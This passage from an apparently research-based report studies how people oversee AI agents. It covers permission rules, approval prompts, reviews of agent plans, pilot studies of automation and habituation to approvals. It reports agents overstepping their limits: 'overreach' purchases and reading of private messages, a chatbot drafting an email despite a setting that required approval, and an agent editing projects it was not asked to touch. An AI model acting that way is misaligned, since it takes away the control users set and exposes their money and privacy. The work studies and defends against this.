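| *Access policies* | | | |
| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both groups that judged cases were more accurate on every task, and the improvement was statistically significant for at least one group on five of the seven tasks. Seeing the list made no significant difference. Experience did little to help people who chose from the list. None of the 13 who regularly used regular expressions got both the a-and-b task and the dates task right.

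The result for dates needs some caution because the correct response was to reject every candidate, and PICK may make people more likely to do that even when a good candidate exists. In the access-policy study, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely to end up with no policy as people who chose from the list. Prasad and colleagues argue that having no policy is safer than accepting a subtly wrong one, since the user at least knows that something needs attention.

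Fifty crowd workers who were not expected to know LTL also used PICK. They identified the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for trained participants in two earlier studies. The comparison favours PICK because the trained participants had to write the formulas themselves, whereas the crowd workers chose from candidates that always included a correct one.

Judging cases also takes effort. Crowd workers who found the right LTL formula judged a median of 8 to 16 cases, depending on the task. A traveller might do this for a rule that governs every future booking, but probably not for each constraint on one trip.

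The cases also have to be easy to judge. Prasad and colleagues did not apply PICK to database queries, partly because a query's result may be a long table that makes sense only in comparison with other tables. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking about types of behaviour. If a table contains several rows for the same user, for example, their tool Socrates might ask whether the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record.

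In one study, 18 computer science students answered these multiple-choice questions correctly 88.5% of the time, but were right only 64.1% of the time when they had to give the output for a specific input. The lower score is compatible with the results for PICK because supplying an output could mean typing out a table or identifying the right people in a crowded photograph, which is harder than accepting or rejecting a short example.

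Socrates removes every program that conflicts with an answer, so one mistake eliminates the program the user wants. It needed four to six questions per task on average. If mistakes are independent, a person who answers 88.5% of questions correctly would get four in a row right only 61% of the time. Socrates found the intended program in all 157 benchmark tasks, but with simulated users who never made a mistake. It also relies on GPT-4o to translate its questions into English. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of a mistranslation negligible because the questions use a small, fixed vocabulary.

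Software can use example cases to help a person choose between two readings of a rule, but cases cannot always rule out every other reading. The algorithm in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) finds the shortest case on which two given temporal rules differ, if one exists. However, *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) shows that no finite set of ordinary examples can separate certain rules from all their alternatives. For example, on any finite set of completed cases, "the refund eventually arrives" gives the same answers as "the refund arrives within *n* days" if *n* is large enough.

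A more serious limit in practice is that the software builds distinguishing cases from differences between the candidates. If every version of the Lisbon constraints leaves out the arrival time, the software has no basis for constructing a case that tests it. The traveller might still notice a noon arrival in a trip the software chose for another reason. PICK also lets users add their own cases, but a traveller who thought to enter "lands at noon on 11 March" as a case to reject would already have found the error.

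## Do rules set in advance protect people better than approving each action?

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people who set standing rules let through more unrequested actions than people who approved every action separately. A constraint such as "total ≤ €600" governs one trip, whereas a standing rule also covers later actions that the user may not have imagined when choosing it. Standing rules are attractive because people can decide once, before the work starts, instead of answering repeated prompts while their attention fades.

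### From a tool to a rule

An agent may have dozens of tools with technical names, and few people would want to write a rule for each. Yan built a prototype that groups tools by their consequences:

1. When the agent connects to a service, a language model reads each tool's name, description and input format. It labels the tool with its possible consequences, such as spending or deleting, and with any sensitive data it handles.
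2. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence.
3. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary software looks up the labels and lets the call through, asks the user or blocks it.

If several rules match, the strictest one applies. Let *K*(*a*) be the consequences of action *a*, and *r*(*k*) the user's rule for consequence *k*. The decision is then

max { *r*(*k*) : *k* ∈ *K*(*a*) }, where allow < ask < never.

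Suppose the Lisbon traveller chooses "allow" for sending messages and "ask" for spending money. A tool that pays for a hotel and emails the confirmation does both, so the agent has to ask.

The user chooses the rules, but the model determines which tools each one covers. If the model doesn't identify a tool as able to spend money, the spending rule has no effect on that tool.

Software applies the rules because a language model may not follow them reliably. In a small test in *DelegationBench* (2026), models read a policy and then chose whether to act or ask. They chose correctly about 90% of the time when the policy permitted them to act, but only 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the scoring, when it did not.

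### A day with a simulated assistant

Yan recruited people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. The 113 included in the analysis supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions as it sorted email, arranged travel to the airport and finished travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls *overreach*. Booking a $35 ride to the airport was part of the task, but buying a $25 lounge pass was not.

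Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approving everything:** the participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a language model let eight actions through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

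In this experiment, Yan assigned every action to a category beforehand instead of using the labelling model, so a sorting mistake by the model could not affect the results. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, belonged to none of the four categories and ran automatically in the group with standing rules.

| | Approving everything (34 people) | Automated review (44) | Standing rules (35) |
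|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than when people had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). On average, each person with standing rules let through 1.4 more overreach actions than someone who had to approve each one. A high share of necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

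Standing rules saved about seven prompts per person, but five of those were for actions outside all four categories, which would have run without a prompt whatever rules people had chosen. The difference in time was too uncertain to count as a saving. Yan expects savings to grow over longer use, since people set the rules only once.

### What happened to the overreach actions

The 35 people with standing rules faced seven overreach actions each, or 245 in total.

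| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, approved by the user | 66, refused by the user |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users had just approved 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead, and 33 of the 35 participants approved at least one.

The rules that settled a decision in advance did fairly well. "Allow" and "never" together decided 46 actions and blocked 31 of them (67%), although the people who chose "never" may have been more cautious to begin with. The weakness was in the prompts, where participants with standing rules refused only 33% of overreach actions, compared with 60% among participants who were asked about every action. If they had also refused 60%, their group would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, almost the same as the other group.

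Yan's data cannot explain why people who had set rules approved prompts so much more often. Part of the gap may exist because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so more permissive people answered them. But that cannot explain the difference in overall blocking, which includes everyone. Choosing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risky cases, but the experiment did not test this.

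### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 chose "ask" in all four categories. Yan distinguishes between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. Someone who chooses "ask" has expressed a preference for deciding case by case but hasn't yet decided any case. For most categories, then, the group with standing rules approved actions one at a time, much like the group asked to approve every action.

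People had good reason to avoid a commitment, because the spending, sending and deleting categories each mixed overreach with actions the user needed. A "never" rule for spending, for example, would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. Only the private-information category consisted entirely of overreach, so "never" rules could have stopped just two of the seven overreach actions without also stopping needed ones.

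Participants' earlier answers fit this explanation. Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples from each category, such as paying a small fee needed for a task and buying an extra the user had not requested. The 35 people with standing rules gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules.

But people also avoided fixed rules that would have worked. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", although "never" would have blocked both overreach actions with no downside. They could not know this in advance, and they may have imagined cases where they would want the assistant to read a message. In 22 cases across the four categories, a participant had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but participants set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

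Choosing "ask" let people change their minds. It led to prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind that the same person had earlier said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details, or they may have given in. A "never" rule would have blocked those 24 actions in either case.

In one survey, people who work with agents professionally were more willing to rule some things out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Only 23% said the same about deletion, and 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time.

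In Yan's experiment, participants in all three groups rated their control highly, and the ratings did not differ reliably between groups. One likely reason is that participants in every group made most of the decisions about overreach themselves. The assistant asked about all seven overreach actions in two of the groups, and about 81% of them in the group with standing rules. Each participant also used only one design, so they could not compare designs. In the Excel study, people showed a clear preference only when they compared the two modes directly.

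### How far the result can be trusted

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but the standing-rules group was too small, so Yan later recruited more people for that group alone. Only 16 of its 35 members came from the randomised phase. An analysis of only the 94 people in that phase gave a similar result. Standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving each action and 19.0 points less than automated review. The later recruits therefore did not create the gap, but 16 people are too few to measure it precisely.

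The difference from automated review is less certain. When Yan applied a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving everything remained statistically significant (*p* = 0.009), but the difference from automated review did not (*p* = 0.068). The reviewing model also sent every overreach action to the user. A model that missed some would have protected people less, so the experiment may overstate how well automated review protects people.

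The designs differed in several ways, including when people made decisions and how many actions each decision covered. The result therefore applies to this version of standing rules, with four broad categories, and not to every rule a user might write. Participants also did not risk their own money or private messages.

"Overreach" may also be the wrong word for some of these actions, because people may have welcomed them. The table shows how often participants approved each one when the assistant asked.

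| Overreach action | Approving everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
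| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, so it makes little sense to count that approval as a failure of protection. Without it, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, and the pattern is the same. Welcome actions can't easily explain the gap between the groups, since all three faced the same seven actions, but they do affect what the gap means. Some people with standing rules may have been happy to get a lounge pass, yet the experiment counts that the same as a deleted record that someone later misses.

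### When the model sorts a tool wrongly

Yan tested the labelling model separately, using 120 tools that three people had labelled by hand. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model chose the right main action for 90%, but its full set of action labels matched the human set for only 69%.

To see how these mistakes would affect users, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the rest. Asking the user about labels in which the model had low confidence reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. It could not catch most of the remaining misses because the model was confident in the wrong labels.

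The model was also inconsistent on difficult tools. Yan had it label ten of them ten times each, and five received different action labels in different runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time.

The 14% is probably too high for everyday tools, since Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. It could be too low for a tool whose developer wants to mislead the model, because Yan tested only ordinary descriptions. The prototype also labels what a tool can do in general, without checking the details of each call, so if one tool can both look up and cancel a hotel booking, the same rule covers both actions.

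These errors would add to the approvals in the experiment. A user who chooses "never" for spending may think all spending is blocked, but the rule does not apply to a spending tool that the model has mislabelled. As with the machine-written constraints in the previous section, the rule on the screen can be exactly what the user meant and still cover the wrong things.

### Rules that fit one case but not the next

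If broad categories lead people to choose "ask", narrower rules might help them decide in advance. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that suggests such rules when the agent requests permission.

An agent answering a product inquiry, for example, may need to search the user's files for prices. Many current tools offer "allow once" or "always allow". A user who chooses "always allow" has approved the search tool for every folder, so the agent can later search the whole home directory without asking. ConLeash instead offers narrower choices, such as only this file or the surrounding sales folder, and prompts the user again if the agent tries to search outside the chosen area.

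ConLeash describes each call by its source *i*, its destination *o*, the sensitivity of the data *τ* and its effects *E*, such as reading or deleting. An earlier permission (*i*′, *o*′, *τ*′, *E*′) covers the new call only if

*i* ⊑ *i*′, *o* ⊑ *o*′, *τ* ⊑ *τ*′ and *E* ⊑ *E*′,

where ⊑ means "falls within". Permission to read files in the sales folder therefore does not cover deleting them or reading files elsewhere. As in Yan's prototype, a language model helps to translate calls into these terms and conventional software applies the rules. In 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had permitted.

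Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary permission system. They granted limited "always allow" permissions in ConLeash 3.5 times as often as unlimited ones in the ordinary system, and 15 preferred ConLeash. This suggests that people are more willing to set a rule when it is narrow and they have a concrete case in front of them. But the number of permissions does not show whether people granted the right ones, which Yan measured.

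A larger study also found people more willing to commit to specific permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people whether an imaginary assistant could share particular pieces of data with particular tools. They answered "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%. In the remaining 55%, they gave an answer for the current case but wanted the assistant to ask again next time. In Yan's experiment, 81% of rules were "ask", but the two figures are only loosely comparable because sharing data is a different decision from spending money or deleting files.

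The answers also show that one rule for a whole category can be too strict for some data or too loose for the rest. When a travel task involved their calendar, people chose "always" 44% of the time, but only 18% when it involved their cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.

Wu and colleagues then trained a system to predict each person's permissions from their earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. But the researchers trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, so these figures exclude requests where people had not committed to either. The system also predicted permission for about 15% of the requests that people had refused. For one person whose choices varied widely between areas of life, it was right only 49% of the time.

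Predictions of this kind assume that past approvals show what people want. Salerno and colleagues argue that people may have approved because they were tired or facing a deadline, and that software should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference. Yan proposes a more cautious version that detects a pattern, such as repeated approval of messages to one person, and suggests a rule for the user to confirm. Even a confirmed rule may not fit the next case. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested six permission assistants with simulated users in three scenarios, and no single design worked best in all of them. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and according to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to the first case might not suit a later one.

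Users therefore need to be able to withdraw a rule, which is often difficult. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In *AC4A* (2026), a model turns plain-language requests into formal permissions for the user to review. These permissions can overlap. If one covers the calendar for July and another covers the whole year, July remains accessible after the user removes the first.

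An agent set to ask before acting may not always ask, either. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", apparently because a model had inferred permission from the request.

Even when a rule is well chosen and the software applies it correctly, an agent can do more than the user asked. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace and asking it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects. Its permissions allowed this because they specified where it could work but not which changes the user wanted.

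## Why do reviewers accept flawed plans?

Standing rules leave most hard cases to a person, who has to judge each proposal as it arrives, and people often judge badly. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the group that left everything to the agent trusted its flawed plans about as often as its correct ones. Tiredness and a stream of prompts explain some of these mistakes, but people also accept a flawed plan when it is the only one they have to review and they have time to examine it. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from airline pilots, who know enough to recognise a bad plan and have good reason to reject it.

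### How a suggestion changes what people consider

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 pilots from eight major airlines to reroute flights around storms. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 commercial hours. One screen showed a map with the route and either the current weather or a one-hour forecast, and another compared the fuel, time and distance of up to four routes.

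Each pilot used one of three versions of the software. Ten drew their own routes point by point, and the computer filled in details such as fuel use and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each problem.

The third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested the effect of a poor suggestion. The computer proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, although a western route was safer. The software treated the forecast as certain and did not account for the possibility that the storms might merge.

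| Version | Worked out routes in more than one direction | Chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Drawing and limits | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The pilots who received the suggestion compared alternatives more than the other pilots did, but chose the poor route most often. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the choice of route, and with ten pilots per group, a difference between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance.

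The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative than the counts. Several of those with the automatic suggestion looked at the suggested eastern route, then worked out a western one. They rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third, and went back to the suggestion because they had no other candidate. They showed no sign of asking what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. One of them, who told the researchers afterwards that he would prefer the western route, had the knowledge to reject the suggestion but did not apply it in time.

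One pilot made this mistake without a suggestion. He drew his own route and ended up between the two storms because he chose each waypoint separately and never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

The first problem shows more directly how a ready-made route can keep pilots from asking a question. The computer's route was reasonable, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer chose it. Of the ten who had to draw their own, only two chose the same route, while six stayed further from the forecast storm. To draw a route, a pilot had to zoom in and decide where to turn south towards the destination. The map then showed that the shorter leg passed close to the storm, and pilots began to wonder how far the storm might move. Most of the pilots who could get the computer's route approved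 it on a map of the whole country, where nothing prompted them to think about that turn.

Layton and colleagues consider "over-reliance" too shallow an explanation. All three groups of pilots had the same weather data, but the software influenced when they looked at it and what they were trying to decide at the time. The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not foreseen this in the first problem. They admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the same uncertainty as the pilots.

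Removing the suggestion would have led some pilots to choose worse routes. In the second problem, the northern route had a tailwind and the southern route had a headwind. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer, and three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Nine of the ten with the limits tool and all ten with the automatic suggestion went north. In the San Antonio problem, one pilot without computer suggestions flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

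*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports results from 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. It concludes that a recommendation early in a person's own thinking affects both how they assess the situation and which solution they choose. This weakens a common argument for human review, that an expert who makes the final decision will catch the software's mistakes.

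The Lisbon plan has a similar effect. A traveller booking alone has to choose a departure time, which gives them a reason to look up when the workshop opens, while one who receives a plan with a flight on 11 March only has to decide whether it looks right.

### Consenting to something unexpected

Under *management by consent*, an aircraft's automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, much as an agent waits at a review step. In the survey *Automation Management Strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred this arrangement to full automation and to automation that acts unless they object. The reason they gave most often was control. Yet 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

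Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots use this control. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, the instructions that air traffic controllers give to aircraft. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance itself was at fault, and in others the automation carried out the clearance inappropriately. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), the same researchers describe the possible conflicts in more detail. Each has a counterpart in travel planning:

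| Conflict | What is wrong | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The instruction conflicts with other constraints or rules | The flight lands after the workshop opens |
| Impossible goal | The instruction conflicts with the current situation, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft | The return flight leaves before the outbound flight lands |
| Less than expected | The automation does only part of the task | The agent reserves a room but does not pay, so the reservation lapses |
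| More than expected | The automation does something extra | The agent also enrols the traveller in a paid loyalty scheme |
| Done differently | The automation does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way | The agent books a flight through a distant airport |

Pilots often missed the conflict and so let the automation go ahead. Time pressure made this worse. They did particularly badly when the automation carried out the clearance incorrectly, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

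Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A reviewer can use a prediction as a checklist of what the plan should contain. A traveller who expects a flight and a hotel will find a missing hotel by checking for each item, but will notice an unwanted loyalty scheme only by also looking for things that should not be there.

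*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when a pilot enters a different landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which makes the old restrictions useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to follow those restrictions. Pilots often do not notice the deletion, because they asked for a new runway and have no reason to check the altitudes.

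Reviewers may miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson's review describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was a cluttered display of similar-looking numbers.

Both high and low trust have been linked to missed problems. In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in automation. People may check less carefully when they trust the source of an instruction, which would explain the first result. The second is more surprising, because suspicion should make a reviewer more careful, but a suspicious reviewer may still not know what to look for. Pilots who distrust automation may also use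 it less and know less about how it behaves, which would make its actions harder to predict.

These pilots were flying a simulated aircraft, so they had less time than someone reading a travel plan. A plan in plain English also gives much better feedback than a 1990s flight computer. But language models can respond to the same request with a different plan each time, so they may be harder to predict than older automation, even for a user who has already approved ten plans.

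### When is a check worth the effort?

People may also accept a flawed plan because checking it does not seem worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) are associated with a cost-benefit account of over-reliance, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. A simple version of this idea is that a check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the plan contains an error, *d* the chance that the check finds it, *L* the loss the person avoids by finding it, and *c* the checking cost. Suppose that a plan has a 10% chance of containing an error, that a check has a 50% chance of finding it, and that the error would waste 60 minutes. The check is then worth 0.10 × 0.50 × 60 = 3 minutes. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

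| Situation | Chance of error, as the reviewer sees it | Chance of finding it | Time worth spending on a 60-minute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 3 minutes |
| The plan is fluent and looks professional | 2% | 50% | 36 seconds |
| The material is unfamiliar | 10% | 10% | 36 seconds |
| Both | 2% | 10% | About 7 seconds |

Fluent writing and unfamiliar material reduce the apparent value of a check by the same amount in this example, but only fluent writing misleads the reviewer. A well-written plan can seem less likely to be wrong even though its chance of error is still 10%. The check is worth three minutes, so a reviewer who gives it 36 seconds is making a mistake. Unfamiliar material reduces the check's actual value, because the reviewer probably would not find the error anyway. Accepting the plan after a quick look may then be reasonable, although asking someone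 who knows the subject would be better.

A favourable impression of a plan is weak evidence that the plan is good. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, people often preferred the less helpful of two plans.

The formula also shows why "read the plan more carefully" can be poor advice. The traveller to Lisbon could reread the plan for ten minutes with almost no chance of finding the wrong date, whereas opening the workshop programme would take about a minute and almost certainly reveal it. If there is a 10% chance that the date is wrong, and a wrong date means missing three hours of the workshop, the one-minute check saves about 18 minutes of workshop time on average.

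Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before designing Waypoint, and the interviews suggest that people do adjust their effort in roughly this way. Participants often skipped planning for small changes and planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems or sensitive components. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result.

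A quick review is sometimes sensible. If a programmer can undo a change in seconds, *L* is small. One participant spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the changes in the plan. Each approach works only if the person does the check they are relying on. Both fail if someone skims the plan because they will read the code, then skims the code because they approved the plan.

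People can also misjudge whether reading a plan is worth the time. One participant read at most a page of any plan before accepting it, and later found that a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. If that section took two minutes to read, reading it would have been worthwhile if the chance of finding such a problem was above one in 15.

The formula does not account for the harm reviewers do when they "correct" a good plan, or for what they look for once they decide to check. Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, and four of the ten still chose the poor route. More effort would not have helped those four unless they had directed it at the uncertain forecast.

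### Do explanations help people find errors?

If checking a plan takes too much effort, the system could help by explaining it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people relied less on wrong predictions when the explanations were easier to follow. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because an easier explanation lowers *c*, the effort of checking.

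Many studies have found that explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. In a 2024 paper, *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that this happens because most explanations do not help the person verify the answer. For the same reason, they argue, explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone.

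The Lisbon agent could explain its choice of flight in two ways. It could say, "I chose 11 March because the workshop begins that day", which is true and sounds sensible but only repeats the reasoning that led to the mistake. That explanation would probably make the traveller more confident in a bad plan. If the agent instead said, "The flight lands at 12:00, and the programme gives an opening time of 09:00", the traveller could see the problem at once.

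Zhu and colleagues tested how well language models' written justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In their human study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-level maths problems. Each student saw eight answers without the model's written reasoning and eight with it. They judged 83.6% correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that the reasoning did harm, but the result gives no sign that it helped.

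The students could apparently solve many of the problems themselves, so they gained little from reading the reasoning. Language models that judged the same answers without first thinking them through were right only 55% of the time, compared with 84.8% when they also saw the reasoning. But models that could work through the problem first reached 85% without seeing it. A justification therefore seems to help most when readers couldn't have done the work themselves, and those readers are also the least able to tell whether it is sound.

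The rest of the study used language models as judges. To measure how useful the justifications were, Zhu and colleagues divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the justification. They then calculated

*v* = ¼(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄)

where each term is the share of answers in one group that the judge assessed correctly after reading the justification. A judge who accepts everything gets 1 for the two groups of right answers and 0 for the two groups of wrong ones, so the score is 0.5, the same as for guessing. Without this adjustment, someone who blindly accepted every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be 90% accurate.

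Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to write some of the least useful justifications, mainly because judges were worse at recognising these models' wrong answers. Training had a similar effect on a smaller model, Tulu 3.1. On grade-school maths, Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that judges had failed to recognise as wrong from the answer alone. The model's justifications helped judges recognise 71.7% of these after an early stage of training, but only 60.2% after a further stage that trained it on which responses raters prefer. The researchers suggest that the model's writing became more fluent and lost the clumsy passages that had revealed its errors.

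This gives some support to the idea that fluent plans seem less likely to be wrong, although the judges were models and the material was maths answers. It also suggests that as planners improve and make fewer errors, the remaining ones may be harder for reviewers to see.

Rewriting the justifications did not reliably help. Numbered steps, a more formal style and simpler language each lowered scores on grade-school maths for every model tested. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain had little effect, because the models' confidence often did not reflect whether they were right.

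Two methods did help, and both added information from outside the original justification. For maths, a model compared the answer with several alternatives and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The comparison method did not work consistently on factual questions, probably because several answers can agree on the same false claim.

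These results fit Fok and Weld's argument and Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which accurate explanations improved people's judgements of a robot's plans. They do not contradict the finding that easier explanations reduce over-reliance in people. A language model does not get bored or decide that a long explanation isn't worth reading, so tests with models as judges cannot show the benefit of saving a person effort. More people may well read an easier explanation, but it will help them find an error only if it contains something that exposes the error.

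Information about how a system works does not necessarily help people reject its wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people received advice on manoeuvres from an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They followed the wrong advice 60.6% of the time when the aid was more transparent and 51.3% of the time when it was less transparent, a difference that was not statistically significant. They accepted correct advice significantly more often than wrong advice, so they were not following the aid blindly.

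### What the plan leaves out

Missing constraints are often the hardest errors to find. If a plan's author doesn't know about a constraint, neither the plan nor an explanation of it will include that constraint. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that relied on a connection between two systems. A network restriction made the connection impossible, but the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head", so the agent could not have found them by searching the code or documentation.

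Let *K* be all the constraints that matter for a task, *M* those the agent knows and *R* those the reviewer knows. There are then three kinds of constraint to consider, which for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

| Who knows the constraint | Example | How someone could catch a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent (in *M*) | The trip must cost no more than €600 | Software can compare the plan with the limit |
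| Only the reviewer (in *R* but not *M*) | The traveller's employer pays only for trips booked on its own site | The traveller has to remember the rule |
| Neither (in *K* but not *M* or *R*) | The organisers have moved the workshop to another building | Someone has to ask or look it up |

A human reviewer is most valuable for checking constraints that only they know, but nothing in the plan reminds them of those constraints. The traveller may know the employer's rule and would answer correctly if asked about it, but a list of flights and hotels does not bring it to mind. Similarly, the pilots in the San Antonio problem knew that forecasts can be wrong, but the suggested route did not show that the software had failed to account for this.

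Reviewers can overlook a missing constraint because of how they understand the task. Felder and colleagues found that practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request, and paid less attention to whether the proposal would work. Checking the agent's understanding cannot reveal a constraint that the request left out. One participant said the main blind spot was "whether the right context was set".

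Rereading a plan will not reveal a constraint that is unknown to both the reviewer and the agent, and a second reviewer with the same knowledge adds little. A display of the agent's assumptions can include only those that the agent has identified as assumptions. The plan with the impossible network connection needed a reviewer from the team that wrote the wiki page, or at least someone who knew to ask that team.

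## What happens to review when approvals are frequent?

A pilot decides whether to approve a course change a few times per flight, while a programmer who approves each action of a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Nearly all the requests are harmless, and the programmer is often thinking about something else when answering them.

### Why attention falls

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. A programmer who has approved 80 harmless commands may approve the next one before reading it. *Vigilance* is sustained watching for a rare signal, and it tends to decline the longer people keep it up.

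People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when searching is their only task. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of dangerous commands from a safer agent, because it proposes fewer of them.

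Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems and follow their advice. They found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other work competes for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent this. People also follow wrong advice from imperfect decision aids, or fail to act when the aid misses something, and neither training nor instructions prevent these errors. A notice telling programmers to read each prompt carefully would therefore probably achieve little.

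### What approval rates can show

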